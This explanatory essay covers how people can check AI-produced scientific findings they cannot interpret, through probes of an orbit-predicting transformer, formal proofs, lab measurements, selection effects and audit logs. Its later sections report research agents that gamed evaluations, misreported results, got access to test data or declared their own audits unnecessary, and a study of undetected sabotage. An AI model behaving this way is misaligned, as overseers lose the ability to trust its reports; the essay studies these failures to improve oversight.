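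Machine-designed wireless chips are a milder case, because the underlying physics is not in doubt. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that a neural network could learn how an arbitrarily shaped metal structure handles high-frequency signals. A search that uses the network in place of slow simulations can then design a structure in minutes. The results look like random patterns. Sengupta said in the university's announcement that people cannot really understand them, but this is an expert's impression, which the group did not set out to measure. Engineers can still check each structure by solving the standard equations of electromagnetism. They do not know why its shape works better than a more regular one, and they would want an explanation if they had to modify it by hand.

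In medical imaging, models have made accurate predictions from features that people could not identify. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had no known way to do. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. These networks scored between 91% and 99% on the same measure and were also tested on images from other hospitals. Obvious proxies explained little of this. Predicting race from body mass index, for instance, scored 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks still succeeded when the researchers filtered out much of the detail in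 the images.

In 2024, William Lotter found that the networks' predictions of race depended partly on technical settings, such as how a hospital takes and processes an X-ray. Some of the signal may therefore come from differences in how hospitals take X-rays rather than from patients' bodies. A model that relied on such a signal would become less accurate if the hospitals changed their equipment, even if it had done well on held-out images.

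### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of an accurate model that generalises wrongly. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict planetary motion. Johannes Kepler had described the shapes of orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

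They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at regular intervals. Each coordinate went into one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. Each bin became a token, so that the network could predict positions the way a language model predicts words. The network had 109 million adjustable weights.

The network's $R^2$ on held-out solar systems was above 0.9999, but a high score is easy to get because planets move little between observations. Judging by the errors in the paper, repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998 when measured against the average position on each orbit. Longer forecasts are better evidence of skill. A hundred steps ahead, the network's squared error was roughly a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

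#### The inductive bias probe

Any finite set of examples is compatible with many rules, so a learner has to favour some rules over others, a preference called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should favour Newtonian rules when it learns something new from a few examples. Their inductive bias probe tests this by training the network further on a small new task, which is called fine-tuning, and then examining how it extrapolates. They repeat this with many different tasks.

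The simplest version uses a toy world in which a counter moves along a line of five positions. The network receives only the moves (left, right or stay). Starting from position 1, the sequence "right" ends at position 2, and so does "right, right, left". For each task, the researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences. A network that keeps track of position should give the same label to any two sequences that end at the same position.

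Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the network's answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The probe then has two measures, which average over datasets and pairs of sequences:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j)\;\big|\;\phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j)\;\big|\;\phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

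R-IB is high if the network treats sequences with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats sequences with different states differently. Both scores are needed because a network that always outputs 1 would get a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. The "untrained" network in the table had random weights before fine-tuning. The LSTM is an older type of network.

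| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

After training on Othello games, the transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet on the probe it did no better than the untrained transformer at recognising identical boards, and worse at telling different boards apart. Part of the reason is that it tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, and telling such boards apart does little to help predict the next move. Its score for telling boards apart (D-IB) was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs that allow different moves.

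The probe seems to miss some information that the transformer trained on games had learned about the board and that is useful in practice. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned both transformers to identify which colour had more pieces. The one trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

#### Five laws of gravity

Two planets almost never have exactly the same state, so the orbit test needs a continuous version of the probe. The state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each small task asks for a different linear function of it. For every pair of inputs, the researchers measure how close the network's answers are across all the tasks:

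$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big]$$

They compare this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then tested force directly. In one experiment they fine-tuned the transformer on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger experiment they used 10,000 simulated systems and asked only for the strength of the force. They gave the transformer's predictions to PySR, along with the true masses and distances, and PySR searched for a formula. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies:

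| Sample | Formula PySR found for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left[\sin\!\left(\dfrac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right]\cdot\dfrac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Here $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's mass and $r$ the distance between them. Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The fourth gives a negative value about half the time, but the strength of a force cannot be negative. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the second formula, with masses in solar masses, gives about 0.54 for all of them. When the researchers gave PySR the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples.

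Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but their method suggests a simpler explanation. Each "galaxy" is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network makes all the predictions, so there is no physical difference between the samples that could lead the network to apply different laws. More likely, the network's predictions follow no short formula, and PySR fitted a different accidental pattern each time, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo would expect with noisy data. The network still failed to learn the law of gravity, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it stores five different laws.

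The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair, because the oracle received the masses directly. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall alike, so a list of positions contains almost no information about $m_1$. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. A network could use those to set the overall scale, leaving only the dependence on distance to work out. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their motion. PySR still recovered a wrong formula, $m_1/e^{r}$, so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

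A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions and the force values at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five systems, and the best models are now much better than these three.

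### What other groups found in orbit models

Two groups replied in February 2026, and they disagree about what went wrong. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to how the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as an unrelated random list of numbers, so the network has to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They found that the original network had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of the true coordinates from its tokens had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. This inaccuracy makes it hard for the network to compute a force that depends on distance.

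They trained new transformers on plain coordinates, adding some noise so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network was given, and looked for physical quantities in its internal numbers. Networks given 100 positions encoded the geometry of the ellipse, such as its length and width, almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Networks given only two positions encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

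The mechanics of a short time step explain why. If $\vec r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\vec a$ is the acceleration, then approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\,\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a(\vec r_t)$$

A network given only the last two positions has every term on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, so it has to compute the acceleration to predict well. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. As with the network that found the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, what the network learned depended heavily on a restriction that people chose.

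The networks with the longer context also made better forecasts, so someone who chose between them by accuracy alone would have picked Kepler's description over Newton's. These experiments used a single fixed strength of gravity, which makes the problem easier. They therefore show what a transformer can learn under favourable conditions, not what the original network had learned.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original network contained information about force and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They trained a similar transformer, froze its weights, and fitted a linear readout to its internal numbers. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout of the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.05. The layers that had changed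 most encoded speed and distance less well than before, though they still encoded mass.

They blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the mass of the Sun. That is a fair criticism of the test on our own solar system, but it doesn't seem to apply to the larger experiment behind the five formulas, which used thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

Their own evidence for Newton's law is also incomplete. The best formula they extracted from the frozen network was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover term made of nested sines, and the inverse-square part contained neither mass. In a simpler formula on their list, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, gravity grows stronger with distance. A correlation of 0.91 might arise if the network tracked distance and the readout turned this into a rough estimate of force. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that many different quantities may be readable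 from a network's internal numbers, and that a readout doesn't show which of them the network uses.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn a simulated supernova. Readouts from the frozen networks had almost no correlation with the star's internal energy, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 because the networks learned the answer during the test. An overseer who relies on fine-tuning alone could overestimate or underestimate what a model had already learned.

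The two results on orbits are compatible, because a network may contain information about force that it does not use when it learns a new task. In a follow-up, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size on orbits and had some of them estimate physical quantities as a side task. Estimating angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the networks' long forecasts. But Christou and colleagues warn that more accurate estimates of physical quantities do not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. Overseers who find a familiar quantity inside a model therefore have only weak grounds for trusting how the model will behave elsewhere.

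### One score, several explanations

Accuracy on held-out data can't distinguish these cases, because held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data. The orbit transformer scored almost perfectly on solar systems it had never seen. But an ellipse, a force law and a patchwork of local rules can all predict such orbits well, and they give different results only when someone changes the task or the conditions.

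A model that people cannot interpret may still contain a familiar concept in an unfamiliar form. The detector with the extra ring seems to be an example, and IAIFI, a physics and AI institute in the United States, describes another. A transformer trained on oscillating systems learned to compute the matrix exponential, the standard way of stepping such a system forward in time. If a system obeys $d\vec x/dt = A\vec x$, its state after a time $\Delta t$ is $e^{A\Delta t}\,\vec x$. Someone reading the transformer's weights directly would find no hint of this. The unnamed pendulum variables may also be a relabelling of angles and velocities.

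An accurate model may contain no single concept. The fine-tuned orbit transformer is the clearest case, and Süel's equations may be another. A new concept is the rarest outcome and the hardest to establish. The formula for cell division is new, but it is a product of two quantities that biologists could already measure. The signals in retinas and X-rays are better candidates for something people have never described, although scanner settings explain some of the X-ray signal.

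When people did identify what a model had learned, they usually had a candidate in mind. Jenkins was looking for a particular term, and Liu and colleagues for the dimensions of an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe works only if someone specifies the world model to test for, and Liu and colleagues describe a similar limit on their readouts. These methods can show whether a network contains Newton's law, but the methods probably could not distinguish a network with an accurate concept that no physicist had thought of from a network with no concept at all.

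## Checking a result without understanding it

An overseer who can't tell what a model has learned can still check whether its results are right. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how far passing guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

| Rank | Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
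|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions | Whether those say what people meant |
| 2 | Executable test | The program or formula gives the right output on the cases tried | Other cases, and whether the mechanism is right |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulation | A particular sample or run gave a particular reading | What the reading means, and what happens elsewhere |
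| 4 | Citation of sources | A source supports the statement | Whether the source is right and the conclusion follows |
| 5 | Proxy score or learned checker | The output resembles earlier outputs that were good | Cases unlike the earlier ones |
| 6 | Expert judgment | A knowledgeable person finds the claim sound | Errors the expert can't see |
| 7 | Agreement between agents | Several programs reach the same answer | Mistakes they share |
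| 8 | The model's own opinion | The model rates its work highly | Nearly everything |

A single result usually contains several claims, with a different check for each. When an astronomy agent decides where to point a telescope, the next image shows whether the decision was good, but the agent's explanation of a spectrum may have no support except its own opinion. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim often makes the others seem more credible.

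### Formal proof

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program in which people or machines write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small core program then checks every step, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need about 150 days to finish it.

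The theorem is much shorter to state. No positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A person still has to read the formal version of this statement, and the definitions it uses, because Lean can't check whether they match what mathematicians mean. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes to serve as counterexamples. Lean's conventions can also make a formal statement differ slightly from the textbook one it resembles. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 when both are natural numbers.

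A reader should also check what the proof assumes. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use it to tell a complete proof from one that uses an unproved assumption.

Recent results on cryptography show how much people can still have to judge after Lean has accepted a proof. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model had found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so the United States has based new encryption standards on them, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than anyone had thought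 possible, at least when the lattices are very large.

A panel of cryptographers then assessed what this meant for the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack currently needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The theorem states that, for a fixed number of lattice components $k$, the number of steps grows with a size $n$ as $n^{O(\log n)}$, where the $O$ hides a constant that may be large. As an invented example, suppose an older attack takes $2^{n/2}$ steps and a new one takes $2^{16(\log_2 n)^2}$. At $n = 1024$, the new attack is slower, taking $2^{1600}$ steps compared with $2^{512}$, but at $n = 8192$ it is faster, taking $2^{2704}$ compared with $2^{4096}$.

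| $n$ | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1024}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{2304}$ |
| 8,192 | $2^{4096}$ | $2^{2704}$ |

The theorem gives the new attack an advantage once $n$ is large enough, but the attack is infeasible at $n = 256$. ML-KEM and ML-DSA become more secure by increasing $k$ while keeping $n$ at 256, so their more secure versions don't bring the attacker closer to that advantage. For the smallest versions of both standards, the panel estimates that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations.

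The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. So although the theorem has had the strongest kind of check, the conclusion that matters to a bank or a hospital rests on expert judgment with some help from AI. The panel expects the attack to improve, and recommends continuing the move to the new standards, using the highest security level each application can support, and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme.

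Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist, has criticised excessive faith in formal verification since the 1970s. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he adds that formal correctness does not show that the Lean statements are equivalent to every claim in the published papers, and he links to a file named "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Someone therefore has to compare the Lean statements with the papers line by line.

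### Executable tests and physical measurements

Most findings can't be proved, but a computer can test many of them by comparing a formula with held-out data or running a program on cases with known answers. Such tests don't depend on what the system reports about itself. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks when none of the results could be verified. But passing a test only shows that a result holds for the cases tried. A formula that predicts held-out data may still be one of many that fit, as when a model in DiscoverPhysics submitted an inverse-square law for a force that didn't follow one.

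Measurements test a claim directly against the world. In the late 2010s, a robotic platform for making thin films mixed each film, measured how well it carried charge, and used the reading to choose the next recipe. If a film was predicted to do well but measured badly, it counted as a failure, however the model had arrived at the prediction. However, an instrument can measure only what it was built to detect. A language model can run a sound experiment, get a real result and attach an invented explanation, and the measurement will not show that the explanation was invented.

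The best-known dispute over a physical check concerns A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its targets were 58 compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes, partly by learning from published ones, and robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning software compared each pattern with the one expected for the target, and counted a synthesis as successful if the target made up more than half of the product. Otherwise, the system tried another recipe. Malone reports that A-Lab ran 355 experiments in 17 days and made 41 new materials.

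Soon after the paper appeared in *Nature* in late 2023, other chemists questioned its identifications. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined each product in a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy* and concluded that none was a new material. They found that the automated fits to the X-ray patterns were often poor and that the analysis had neglected disorder. The calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own set of positions in the crystal, but in a real furnace two similar metals may mix at random over the same positions. An ordered arrangement usually produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, so a sample without them is more likely to be disordered. According to the critics, about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

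Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did make and measure real samples, so the dispute leaves much of the case for automation intact. But it undermines the claim of novelty, which no X-ray measurement alone could establish. A-Lab's predictions left out a possibility that specialists routinely consider, and repeating the same measurement with the same software would have repeated this conceptual error.

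### Weaker checks

Citations, the next kind of check, show where a statement came from but not whether it is correct. For example, a medical agent can point to a real shadow on an X-ray and still make the wrong diagnosis. A finding expressed in non-standard variables may have no sources to cite, so a lack of sources is not evidence against it.

 

Learned checkers are models trained to recognise good answers. Programs that predict protein shapes, for instance, also give a confidence score for each part of the structure. The score is useful, but it reflects how often similar predictions were right. If a protein is unlike any in the training data, the score can be high even when the prediction is wrong, and nothing reveals the error as a failed executable test would.

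Ding and colleagues rank expert judgment below learned checkers because people can be misled. That ranking is debatable, since specialists caught A-Lab's errors. But experts do tend to favour ideas like their own.

Language models that judge research favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own output. If a system keeps the drafts its paired reviewer scores highly, it learns to produce what that reviewer favours, and the two may come to agree without the research improving. Of the 26 works that Ding and colleagues classified in detail, 62% used a language model as a reviewer and only 8% reported a real-world or laboratory test.

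### New conditions and deliberate changes

As the orbit-predicting transformer showed, held-out data can leave out the same cases as the training data. Suppose a program times pendulums of different lengths $L$, in metres, and finds that the period in seconds is $T = 2.006\sqrt{L}$. The textbook formula is $T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. The two formulas agree on Earth, and a million more measurements in the same room wouldn't show which is right. On the Moon, a one-metre pendulum takes 4.94 seconds, but the program's formula still gives 2.01. A single measurement there would show that the formula is incomplete, even to someone who didn't understand it.

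An overseer can test an opaque model the same way, by looking for conditions in which its predictions differ from a rival's and then running the experiment. The inductive bias probe described earlier applies this idea to networks by changing the task instead of the place.

Deliberate changes also help to separate causes from coincidences. The research institute Ai2 makes AutoDiscovery, an agent that looks for surprising patterns in data. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes a group of students who used it on records of ageing lithium batteries. The agent suggested that routine health tests might themselves wear the batteries out. The evidence was a correlation, which could have other explanations. For example, technicians may test a battery more often when it already looks weak. Frequently tested batteries would then wear out sooner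 even if the tests did no harm, and the same pattern would appear in held-out records from the same laboratory. To find out whether the tests cause wear, someone has to assign batteries at random to frequent or infrequent testing and compare how long they last.

Another group was inserting a light-sensitive segment into proteins. AutoDiscovery found that successful insertions were held by a few strong contacts instead of many weak ones. This pattern held for every design the group had tested in the laboratory. A harder test would be to build new designs, including some that should fail if the pattern is right.

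### Checking a formula against theory

When a subject has a well-developed theory, a program can check whether a formula follows from it. Cristina Cornelio, Sanjeeb Dash and colleagues described one such program, AI-Descartes, in *Nature Communications* in 2023. It first finds formulas that fit the data, then uses an automated theorem prover to test whether background theory implies them. When a formula doesn't follow exactly, the system can estimate how far it is from one that does. For example, a version of Kepler's law that ignores a planet's mass can count as nearly right for the solar system.

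AI-Hilbert, which an overlapping team described in 2024, uses theory and data together during the search. It writes both the theory and the law as polynomials, and looks for a law that it can build from the theory's equations. A simplified example shows what the result looks like. For a light planet on a circular orbit of radius $D$, with period $P$ and angular speed $\omega$, around a star of mass $M$, the theory supplies two equations:

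$$\omega^2 D^3 - GM = 0, \qquad \omega P - 2\pi = 0$$

Kepler's third law then follows from this identity:

$$GMP^2 - 4\pi^2 D^3 = -P^2\,(\omega^2 D^3 - GM) + D^3(\omega P + 2\pi)(\omega P - 2\pi)$$

Both terms on the right contain an expression that the theory sets to zero, so the left side must be zero too. Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying out the brackets, without knowing how the program found it. The derivation also gives a reason to trust the law for planets that nobody has observed, which a good fit alone does not.

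This check can reject a correct result if the theory is wrong. In 1900, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about 43 arcseconds per century. A program that found an accurate formula for the extra motion could not have derived it from Newton's laws, so an overseer who required a derivation would have rejected a correct result fifteen years before Einstein explained it. AI-Hilbert partly addresses this by using data to choose between conflicting assumptions. In one test, its developers supplied both Newtonian and relativistic assumptions about light, and it selected the relativistic ones, but it could not have done so if they had left those out.

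Non-standard variables create a more basic difficulty. No theory of optics mentions AutoSciLab's $z_2$, so a theorem prover cannot derive a formula containing it until a person relates $z_2$ to quantities in the theory. When a derivation fails, running another experiment is therefore better than rejecting a formula that keeps predicting correctly.

### Choosing the best of many runs

Automated systems can run an experiment hundreds of times and report the best result. This inflates the score even when every individual run is honest. Suppose several programs answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, so that each has a true accuracy of 50%. On a test of $n$ questions, their scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/n}$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 questions. If the programs guess independently, the best score is on average:

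| Number of runs | Best score on 100 questions | Best score on 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 50.6% |
| 20 | 59.3% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 51.3% |

A single guesser has about a 3% chance of scoring 60 or more out of 100, a result many journals would accept as statistically significant. With twenty guessers, the chance that at least one does so is about 44%. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell how many guessers there were. Testing the top scorer once on new questions solves this problem, because a guesser's expected score on them is 50%. The perovskite formula was selected from a very large search, so its score on held-out compounds is the better evidence for it.

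Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two research agents let test scores influence which study they select. Each agent had to choose the best of five candidate studies, which the researchers had ranked by their results on training and validation data (the data meant for making such choices). In the normal version, the test scores followed the same ranking. The researchers then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. An agent that ignored test scores, as it should, would have chosen the same candidates as before. Instead, The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst-ranked candidate to choosing it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%.

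Selection effects are especially hard to detect when nobody understands the finding. An unfamiliar formula that scored well by chance looks much like one that is true, and the score is often the only evidence available.

### What reviewers can inspect

To correct for selection, a reviewer needs to know how many runs there were. Supplying that number is one purpose of a provenance record, a log that links each claim to the hypothesis, data, code and runs that produced it. Ding and colleagues' audit of 24 research systems measured how often developers publish the parts of such a record. Their proposed reporting checklist includes three items that the audit did not measure.

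| What to report | Problem it addresses | Minimum evidence | Systems that report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | Hidden human work | A list of those points | 88% |
| Code | Runs nobody can repeat | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Attempts and selection | Showing only the best result | Number of attempts and the rule for choosing | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | Runs nobody can repeat | A record that allows a rerun | 38% |
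| Check of novelty | Old ideas presented as new | The method, with a sample checked independently | 38% |
| Source of baselines | Weak comparisons | Where each came from and how much tuning it had | Not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | A system approving its own work | A judge other than the system that made the claim | Not measured |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Choosing problems to suit the results | A dated registration | Not measured |

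The percentages describe what developers released, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether the code runs. One person did the main classification from the full papers. A second person reclassified ten systems from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first 90% of the time about released files, but only 60% of the time about novelty checks and selection rules. The sample ends in mid-2026 and includes many preprints. The gap between code and traces is probably real, since it also appears among the 19 systems for AI research, but the exact figures for novelty checks and selection rules could easily change.

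Random seeds deserve more attention in systems that devise their own variables than their place on a general checklist suggests. The Columbia pendulum program's variables changed each time it was restarted. Another laboratory with the code, but without the seed or the trained weights, could therefore reproduce the accuracy of the forecasts without ever seeing the two variables that the researchers had failed to name.

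Some newer systems build the record as they work. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes an audit that traces each reported number to an output file, a record of the run and the script that generated it. Timestamps show whether the run came before the number, and hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) show whether the files have changed since. Zitnik and colleagues want AI to keep a similar record in biomedicine, with scientists choosing the experiments.

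### Whether full logs help reviewers find errors

A finished paper can hide problems in the experiments behind it. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the agents data in which 20% or 30% of the test labels were wrong, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its twenty runs. In those runs it had replaced the supplied data with its own or used only part of it; it had not looked at the test answers. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the change in data. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript could not detect even an entirely invented set of experiments.

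To measure how much logs help, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four flaws: poor choice of benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selective reporting. Half of each set contained the flaw. A language model then judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
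|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the papers alone were almost useless to this reviewer. The experiment is limited because the researchers planted some of the flaws themselves, which may have made them easier to find, and because the reviewer was a small model from 2025 with instructions written for these four problems.

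False alarms are also a serious problem. With full logs, the model caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 submissions are flawed. The model would flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the other 900, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be mistaken, and someone would have to check every warning. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) reports that authors have confirmed and fixed errors that agents found in their work, but also that an auditor's own mistakes can make a correct result look wrong.

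People seem to benefit from logs too, at least with help. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint of every action. Separate audit agents can search these checkpoints, rerun analyses and answer a scientist's questions. Scientists working with an audit agent found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. This comparison combines fuller records with AI assistance, so it doesn't show how much the records contributed. An audit agent also discovered that the system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The researchers found the round where this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and repeated the affected work.

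Logs can also show differences between systems that don't appear in their results. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, three leading models had similar success rates, between 84% and 89%. But Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 made 0.08, according to the language model that judged the records. Most of Claude's errors were in using tools, while most of GPT-5.4's were in reasoning.

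The system that did the research should not decide whether anyone reads its logs. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated project that ran for 22 rounds without an auditor, after the agent acting as scientist had written "no audit needed" in its notes. When the developers added an auditor, all 105 of its audits found a problem that needed a response. An auditor that never passes anything may be too strict, so these problems may not all have been serious. *ARIS* (2026) recommends a reviewer from a different family of models, with no memory of the project, and has it look for warning signs such as a paper that reports only the best random seed.

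All these audits mainly check for accidents and bad habits, but deliberate deception is harder to catch. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors scored 0.588 at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

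## Translating machine concepts into human ones

People can't tell what a finding's variables mean from proofs, tests and logs. The variables' meaning is easiest to work out when a formula combines familiar quantities in an unfamiliar way.

### A combination that scientists could name

The cell-division formula that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program found for Xavier Trepat's group was of this kind. According to IBEC's *Physical forces regulate cell division*, an announcement from Trepat's institute, the group measured the forces on hundreds of cells in experiments that lasted more than 24 hours. The formula multiplies a cell's size by what Quanta Magazine describes as squeezing by its neighbours, but the group measured tension, which is a pull. In a sheet of cells, tension is a force per unit of length, so multiplying it by an area gives an energy:

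$$\frac{\text{N}}{\text{m}} \times \text{m}^2 = \text{N}\cdot\text{m} = \text{J}$$

Suppose one cell covers 400 square micrometres under a tension of 2 millinewtons per metre, and another covers 200 under a tension of 4. Both have an energy of 0.8 picojoules, so the formula treats them alike despite their different sizes. Physicists already had the concept of energy, so the biologists only had to recognise it.

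The team reported that mechanical energy predicts the length of G1, the phase in which a new cell grows before copying its DNA. This is a narrower finding than a rule for when cells divide. A later review, *Nucleus-Cytoskeleton Crosstalk During Mitotic Entry*, says that tension and mechanical energy are both good predictors of G1 in a line of kidney cells, so tension alone may account for much of the predictive power.

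Naming the quantity also didn't reveal a mechanism. The predictive models rest on correlations in 120 cells. The group used light to control how strongly cells contract, but that experiment tested whether a drop in tension just before division helps a cell become round. Testing the formula itself would require changing a cell's mechanical energy and seeing whether G1 became shorter or longer.

A neural network's latent variables come without symbols that anyone can look up. Researchers have developed several ways of relating them to human concepts.

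### Regressing known quantities on latent variables

The most direct way is to ask whether a familiar quantity can be calculated from the latent variables. A researcher needs a trained model and a set of cases in which someone already knows the quantity's true value, $y$. The researcher runs the model on those cases, records its internal numbers $h$, and fits

$$y \approx w \cdot h + b$$

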